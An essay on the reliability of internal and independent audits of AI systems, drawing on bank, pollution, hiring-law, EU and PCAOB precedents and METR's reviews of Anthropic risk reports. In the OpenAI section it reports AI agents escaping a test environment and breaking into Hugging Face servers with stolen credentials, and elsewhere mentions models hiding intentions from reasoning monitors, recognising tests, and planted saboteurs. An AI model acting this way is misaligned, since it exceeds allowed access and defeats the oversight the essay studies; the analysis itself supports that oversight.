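Internal audit slows people down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws in the methods and delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that delay can also serve a company's interests, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is not very convincing, because internal auditors would not normally check the answers in a product demonstration.

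The shortage of candidates who know both AI and internal audit is harder to overcome. Schuett recommends that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. In the meantime, an internal auditor with full access to a model's test results may not notice that the tests were too easy.

### What American bank regulators say about independence

SR 26-2, the model risk guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, gives some support to organisations that check their own models. It states that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

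Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the 2011 guidance made effective challenge depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". That guidance also covered separate reporting lines, pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers in detail. The new guidance leaves out that detail and no longer lists incentives as a condition, though it still lists expertise, independence and standing. It also mentions conflicts between developers' and validators' incentives as something for banks to manage.

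The regulators are right that a separate department is no use if nobody in it understands the model. Skill and effort help a validator recognise a defect, but the structure of the organisation affects how the validator reports it. If the insurer's validator answers to the manager who promised the board a new CV model by March, the validator may do rigorous work and then describe a serious fault as a "minor limitation".

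The regulators based the guidance on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They cite no comparison of banks with different structures. Their statement is about validation, so it does not settle whether outsiders can rely on an internal audit. A bank could comply by having a skilled colleague of the developers validate a model, as long as the colleague's bonus did not depend on the launch and someone senior would listen to the objections.

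### The case against relying on insiders

An internal auditor's salary, promotion and next job all depend on the organisation. Even if the board controls the auditor's pay, the auditor may hope to move into management, and the managers being audited may later decide whether that happens. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

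Managers can also influence what gets audited. They might describe a risky system as an experiment that is not ready for audit, or approve a budget that covers policies and paperwork but not a specialist who can test models. The auditors could then report honestly on everything they examined and still miss the main danger. The pressure is likely to be greatest where a finding would do the most damage. In the invented figures, the internal auditor reports 60% of recognised defects on average, but the rate might be 90% for an out-of-date policy and 20% for a fault that would lead to the chief executive's favourite project being cancelled.

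People outside the organisation rarely see the results of internal audits. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard these audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways. Outsiders cannot find out whether a particular audit was poor, and their distrust does not prove that it was.

A company's public statements about its internal audits can give outsiders little assurance. Suppose the auditors recognise about 60% of defects and the company publicly mentions only one in ten of those. The public then hears of about 6% of all defects. If the company announces that its internal audit found nothing serious, the chance of a defect falls only from 20% to 19%. The board has much better grounds for confidence than customers do, because it receives the full reports.

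Keeping internal audits private can make staff more candid. A New York recruiter may admit to an internal auditor that the team confirms rejections in batches, but say nothing if the answer might appear in a newspaper. Publishing every internal report in full could make the reports less honest. A company could instead publish how many serious findings its auditors made, how many it has fixed and how long the oldest has been open.

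Companies might also set up internal audit mainly for appearances. Schuett tells frontier developers that the first to set up an internal audit team would probably get most of the public-relations benefit. That may persuade a reluctant company, but the benefit would come as soon as the company announced the team, whether or not the team ever found anything.

### What insiders have found, and what happened next

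Internal audit has long been used in other industries, and Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention, higher financial performance and lower perceived risk. Perceived risk is the weakest of these measures, because managers may feel safer after an audit even if the actual risk has not fallen.

In *Internal Audit, Alternative Internal Audit Structures and the Level of Misappropriation of Assets Fraud*, Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) combined a fraud survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand with a separate survey about internal audit. Organisations with internal auditors were more likely to detect and report fraud. Those that outsourced all their internal audit work were less likely to do so than those that kept at least some of it in-house, which fits the argument that insiders see more. But organisations chose whether to have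 internal auditors, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The surveys also could not measure undetected fraud.

There is no comparable study for AI. When Schuett argued that frontier developers should have an internal audit function, he found no public sign that any of them did, so researchers had nothing to compare. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic's own methods caught all three planted saboteurs, but nobody at Anthropic had a reason to hide that result, whereas a real finding might delay a product and so give staff a reason to hide it.

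Amazon's experience with a CV-screening model is closer to the insurer's situation. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Engineers began work in 2014 and trained the model on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the model marked women down, for instance when a CV contained the word "women's". Engineers corrected the faults they knew about but could not rule out others, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The people who found the fault were insiders but not a formal internal audit team. Job applicants learned about it only in 2018, when former insiders spoke anonymously to a journalist.

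Some insiders do publish their findings, such as the inspector general at the US Department of Agriculture. An inspector general works inside a department but has legal rights that company auditors lack, including the right to see records and report directly to Congress. Those rights did not stop President Trump from dismissing the department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. The office still published its critical report on AI in 2026.

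#### A finding that nobody followed up

Internal auditors can find and report a defect that the organisation then leaves in place, as happened at Equifax. *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2019) describes an internal audit from 2015, two years before attackers broke into the company. The auditors found that Equifax had a backlog of more than 8,500 known software vulnerabilities, relied on an "honor system" for installing patches, and had no complete inventory of its equipment.

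Equifax did not do a follow-up audit, and several of the problems remained when the attackers broke in. An outside auditor might have found the same backlog in 2015, but would not necessarily have had more power to make managers clear it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

What auditors learn also depends on what other employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how much staff can tell outside evaluators without risking their jobs.

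In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. It asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of the three employees OpenAI later dismissed had worked on the company's own investigation. The three were Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who studied whether models behave as intended; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

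News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. On 9 October, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR.

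The researchers gave their side in posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies:

| Researcher | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. |
| Wang | OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to end the access. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |
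| Balesni | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders and kept his managers informed. |

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information to the press. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

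The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or harming the researchers further. The researchers have given more detail, but they have an obvious interest in being believed. Wang says her case did not involve an outside evaluator, so the three dismissals may not have had the same cause.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, which gives Aschenbrenner's side, the main official reason in his case was a memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. In that case too, the company and the employee disagreed about what an employee could safely share. A departing OpenAI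 economist separately accused the company of silencing research. OpenAI denied it and said it had expanded its economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious if they do not know which rule their colleagues broke. Suppose staff stop volunteering information, and the outside auditor's chance of seeing a defect falls from 50% to 30%. The chance of a defect after a clean report then rises from 13.8% to 16.4%, although the auditor is as skilled and honest as before.

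The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI did include METR in its November pilots, and no public evidence links the pilots' narrow terms of access to the dismissals.

The insurer can avoid some of this uncertainty with a short written rule that lets staff answer any question from an approved auditor about the system under review without asking their manager. The rule lists what they must not hand over, such as passwords and customers' medical records, and names somebody outside the audited department who can settle doubtful cases the same day. If the insurer suspects an employee has broken the rule, the managers whose work is under audit should have no part in the investigation.

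### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for combining competence with independence. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 189 large American companies and compared their answers with the quality of the companies' accounts. Companies whose internal auditors were both competent and independent tended to have better accounts. This fits the multiplication in the invented figures, where a high chance of recognising a defect helps little if the chance of reporting it is close to zero.

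There is also some evidence that following up old findings helps. Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011) studied 214 companies in *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses*. Companies whose internal auditors monitored the repair of earlier problems disclosed fewer serious weaknesses in their financial controls. This may be because well-run companies are more likely both to have good controls and to check on repairs. But follow-up takes little effort, and Equifax was breached after it failed to follow up an audit's findings.

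The best evidence on auditors' careers comes from companies that use internal audit to train future managers. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* that these companies had poorer financial reporting, although some extra controls reduced the problem. The insurer could require a cooling-off period for auditors who leave as well as for those who join, so that no auditor takes a job in a department within a year of auditing it.

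Internal auditors usually report to the board's audit committee. *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment that tested this arrangement with 172 experienced internal auditors. When the risk of fraud was high, auditors who had to report to the audit committee felt more personally threatened than those who reported to management, and they gave lower assessments of the risk.

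The auditors were judging a hypothetical case, so they might behave differently in a real one. The result suggests that a formal reporting line to the board is not enough, but it does not justify sending findings only to managers, who could then bury them. The insurer's audit committee could meet the head of internal audit privately every quarter, ask which findings were hardest to raise, and check a year later whether the people who raised them have been passed over for promotion.

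Whistleblower contacts and published summaries of internal findings are reasonable ideas, but Schuett cites no test of whether they make AI audits more reliable. An organisation can collect some evidence of its own. For example, the insurer's audit committee could ask a trusted outsider to plant ten harmless faults, such as an expired approval or a wrong cut-off score, in copies of its AI systems and their records. The internal auditors would know that such tests happen, but not when.

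If four of the ten faults reached the committee, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the committee would learn little from the total. It would learn more by tracing each of the six missing faults through the auditors' working papers to find out whether the auditors never saw it, saw it and thought it was normal, or wrote it down and then removed it after a conversation with the manager.

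## How much assurance independent third-party audits give

An outside auditor doesn't depend on the insurer's managers for promotion, so it should be more willing than an employee to report bad news. But if the insurer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to please the insurer. A field experiment in India measured how much this arrangement can distort audits and the effect of changing it.

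### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of factories with high pollution potential since 1996. Each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

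Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. They left about half under the usual system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
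| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for dust and soot, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers'.

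Across all the pollutants, the results were:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reading was over the limit | 44% | 38% |
| The same chance after the auditor had reported it as within the limit | 34% | 8% |

The last row is calculated from the others, assuming that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. If they sometimes did, both chances in that row are higher. A clean report reduced the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34% under the usual system, but was much stronger evidence of compliance under the new one.

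Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations when the factory wasn't paying them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

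### How far the experiment applies to AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that an auditor can be outside the organisation, hold a licence and rotate between clients, and still file misleading reports. The EU's rules for auditing online platforms also rely on rotation and bans on conflicting business, and leave the platform to choose and pay its auditor. The experiment can't show whether outside auditors do better than internal ones, because both systems it compared used outside auditors.

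Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They also describe research that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

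The method would work well for some AI audits. Suppose an outside firm checks 100 rejected applications at the insurer and invents the results for ten of them. If the audit committee pays a second auditor to recheck 20 of the 100 at random, the recheck has a 90% chance of including at least one invented result. The second auditor could also recalculate the CV model's impact ratios from the original data.

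Judgements about the most capable models are harder to recheck. Two competent evaluators can look at the same evidence and honestly disagree about whether a model might sabotage its developer's research. If each evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with the other, both would have a reason to give the conventional answer. Paying evaluators for accuracy makes sense only when somebody can establish the right answer.

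Gujarat also had enough audit firms to assign them at random, with 42 working in the first year, and its regulator punished factories. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. A truthful audit of an AI system may have much less effect if nobody with power over the company acts on it.

### Hiring tools in New York City

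New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit, but the employer decides whether its hiring tool falls under the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

Those figures don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have concluded that their tool fell outside the legal definition because recruiters were involved. Outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

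When employers can choose not to publish their audits, the published results can also look too good, even if every audit is accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 employers have biased tools. If 14 of the 70 employers with good results publish their audits, but only two of the 30 with bad results do, one in eight published audits shows bias, although three in ten employers have biased tools.

Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% went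 to the wrong place.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described auditors also having difficulty getting data from employers and software suppliers, and who disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help to explain why a law requiring independent audits led to so few public ones.

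### Large platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act leaves less room for companies to exempt themselves, because the European Commission names the platforms and search engines that need an annual audit. It named the first 19 in April 2023, and their first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors must aim for reasonable assurance and give an opinion on each duty that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a critical report, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It must also publish the audit, but can remove confidential information.

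This gives the public a paper trail that New York's law doesn't provide. But the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so an auditor who accepts them too readily may pass a weak system. In the first round, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had a legal reason for caution, but readers learned least where the regulator suspected a problem.

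The Commission issued the first fine under the act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over matters such as its misleading blue ticks. The case didn't come from an audit, and the Commission had opened it about a year before the first audits were published. No official body routinely repeats a random sample of the auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The number of positive opinions is therefore weak evidence of how many problems the auditors missed.

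### Financial auditors under inspection

Financial auditing has the longest record of outside inspectors checking the work of independent auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the audit firm had enough evidence for its opinion.

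| Year of inspection | Inspected audits without enough evidence, all firms | The four largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

These rates overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors choose some audits because they look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong, since an auditor who skipped a test may have reached the right opinion by luck. Still, these firms had detailed standards, licences and two decades of inspections. AI auditors have none of these yet, so the insurer would be unwise to assume that an outside firm has done all the work its report implies.

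### Insiders and outsiders at Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, along with reviews by an internal team and by METR. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Both reviews broadly accepted this judgement but found weaknesses in the argument.

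METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR's follow-up question led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Pressure of this kind might teach a model to hide bad intentions from people who read its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic re-examined evidence it already had, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

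Anthropic also made other changes in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, and METR had added some new ones. They still disagreed on some points. For example, METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its results hadn't been distorted by the model recognising tests without saying so in its reasoning.

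METR's reviewers still depended heavily on Anthropic. They couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of the difference in effective computing power that had gone into two models. They planned to check its written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but by publication they had interviewed only one, whose account broadly matched the answers. A company trying to deceive METR could probably have succeeded.

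METR had also read a draft of the internal team's review. This helped METR find weak points quickly, but it meant the two reviews were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

Anthropic made fairly small redactions, on matters such as how it trained its models and filtered their data. METR saw the missing passages and judged that the company had good reasons to withhold them. It also persuaded Anthropic to disclose more about some of them. Outside review like this is useful even when the passages stay secret, because readers learn that someone outside the company has seen them and thinks the redactions are fair.

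#### Four reviews with different evidence

METR's later work on Anthropic ranged from a brief reading of one document to weeks inside the company:

| Subject and date | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers and interviews | Reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's own test scores, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests by METR | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
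| Misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | More than eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR supplemented the company's information with its own tests, which it had ten working days to run. A customer who read only that an independent body had evaluated the model might assume the evaluation was much more thorough.

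Anthropic redacted most heavily where METR had seen the most, as might be expected, because a reviewer can only reveal confidential information it has seen. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how open a company has been. To judge that, readers need to know what the reviewer saw as well as what the company removed.

#### What METR found in 2026

Outside reviewers haven't always endorsed Anthropic's arguments. The company's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

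In August, Anthropic published a risk report. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

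The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy might have passed it. METR could see how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises the company for disclosing alarming information that it didn't have to reveal, but presumes that it hasn't left out the worst. Readers of the public version have to presume this too, while someone with access to the private version can test part of it.

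METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October to assess research speed, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days of staff time on one question, more than the insurer has for all its audits in 2027. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times that earlier rate.

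Part of that uncertainty came from the choice of comparison. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores implied a rate of 1.9 times, while an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that the earlier Anthropic models were better than their scores indicated or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic staff could have done the same calculations, but outsiders had less reason to publish only the most convenient result.

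METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, to show where its conclusions depended on missing evidence. The table lets readers discount particular conclusions instead of trusting or rejecting the whole assessment. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

In these reviews, METR found errors, gaps and unhelpful wording after insiders had worked on the same material. The reviews can't show what share of the problems METR caught. Nobody knows the true risk from the models, so neither METR's work nor the insiders' can be checked against anything like the engineers' readings.

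### How few AI audits use an independent auditor

Most published audits of whole AI systems have no independent external auditor, according to an August 2026 review of 58 documents by Davis and colleagues. Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach, and developers took part in 47%. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

The figures are rough, because only 45% of the documents used the word "auditor", and many of those didn't explain who the auditor was or what qualifications they needed. About two-thirds of the documents split the work among several groups, with an average of three kinds of participant. Such teams may understand a system better than a lone outsider would. One paper on radiology recommended that a radiologist and a data scientist review together every case in which the AI failed. But if the data scientist built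 the system, the team is partly checking its own work.

Audits rely on insiders largely because access is limited. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. A more independent auditor would still have needed rights to information held by the suppliers.

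Other industries have arranged such rights. Under an international programme for medical devices, participating authorities get full access to the systems they audit, even though manufacturers also have trade secrets to protect. The AI review consists mostly of proposals collected in 2024, so it is better evidence of how researchers imagined AI audits than of what companies do now.

### Narrow scope and false comfort

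An outside audit can be honest and still leave out the most dangerous part of a system. The auditors of pymetrics, whose software screens job candidates, examined one product and excluded others because they couldn't access them. They disclosed this, but a customer who saw only the headline might have assumed the audit covered everything the company sold.

A clean report can increase harm if it encourages people to rely more on a system. In the invented figures for internal and outside auditors, an outside auditor's clean report reduced the chance of a serious defect from 20% to about 14%. If the insurer responded by letting its customer-service agent handle twice as many conversations, and the harm from a defect grew in proportion to use, expected harm would rise by 38% even though the audit was accurate.

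Aviation has far stricter audits than AI, but they did not prevent the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite investigations that found that changes to the flight-control software had not been adequately reviewed and that pilots had not been trained to handle related errors. They use the crashes to argue for auditing AI as a whole system. The crashes also show that having an audit system does not guarantee that somebody has checked the important parts.

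Even a limited audit can be more useful to the insurer than none, because it can answer a specific question well. If the auditors confirm that the agent can't open another customer's claim file, the insurer can rely on that control until somebody changes it, but it shouldn't use the same report to justify letting the agent pay claims. Frontier developers can make clearer what an audit does and doesn't cover by publishing its scope and AI Assurance Level alongside the result.

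### Capture, leaks and the shortage of auditors

Auditors can lose their independence from a company even if it doesn't pay them. They may want to keep their access, their free computing credit or their friendships with the company's staff. Paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't remove these incentives. A right of access that the company can't withdraw would protect independence better, as would having someone other than the company choose the auditor.

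More independence may increase the risk of leaks, since each outside team is another group that could reveal secrets. In the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic first shared its draft with a small team within METR, which could discuss it with Anthropic staff in a private channel. The two organisations later relaxed the rules so that METR's other core staff could comment. This compromise is slower than sharing everything at once, but it lets an auditor consult colleagues without sending every secret to all of them.

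Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The comparison is fair for contracts and meeting minutes but less reassuring for model weights, because a company can never get a stolen copy back. An auditor who only needs to query the model shouldn't receive the weights.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix by contract. If ten developers each needed four assessments a year as large as METR's study of research speed, the work would take 5,600 working days, or about 25 people working full-time. The range of expertise needed is a bigger obstacle than the headcount, because no one person can judge biological weapons, computer security, machine learning and company governance equally well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors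 to cover the gaps. Someone in the lead organisation would still need to know enough to notice when a subcontractor's work was poor.

Expanding audits rapidly could lower their quality. If a law suddenly required hundreds of audits, companies might hire whoever was available, and inexperienced firms could win work by promising a quick report. Similar competition in Gujarat led to cheap, unreliable audits. Starting with the developers of the most capable models would give auditors time to train, though it would leave other companies' customers without the same protection.

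### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, which would give them public authority, but the nonprofit could update its methods faster than a government department. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund studies of how good the audits are, and to publish the results.

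Some evidence suggests that inspection improves financial audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that blocked them. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but the findings are consistent with it.

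An overseer can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, planned to inspect. The information came from PCAOB employees, including some who had moved to KPMG. KPMG staff reworked audit files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that included this conduct. An overseer of AI auditors would need the same protections it demands of others, such as cooling-off periods and tight control over inspection plans.

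Random inspection works well for a firm that does many similar audits. If the overseer reopens 20% of audits, a firm that cuts corners on ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them reopened. A firm auditing frontier AI might do only two audits a year. The chance of at least one being reopened is then 36%, so the firm could go for years without an inspection.

The overseer could instead reopen a small part of every frontier audit. It might rerun one test, trace one conclusion back to the evidence and interview one employee the auditors had not met. It could also plant harmless faults in a test system and see how many each auditor reported, which would give buyers their first direct comparison of auditors' skill. But for now, the overseer would have to hire from the same small group of qualified people that the auditors need.
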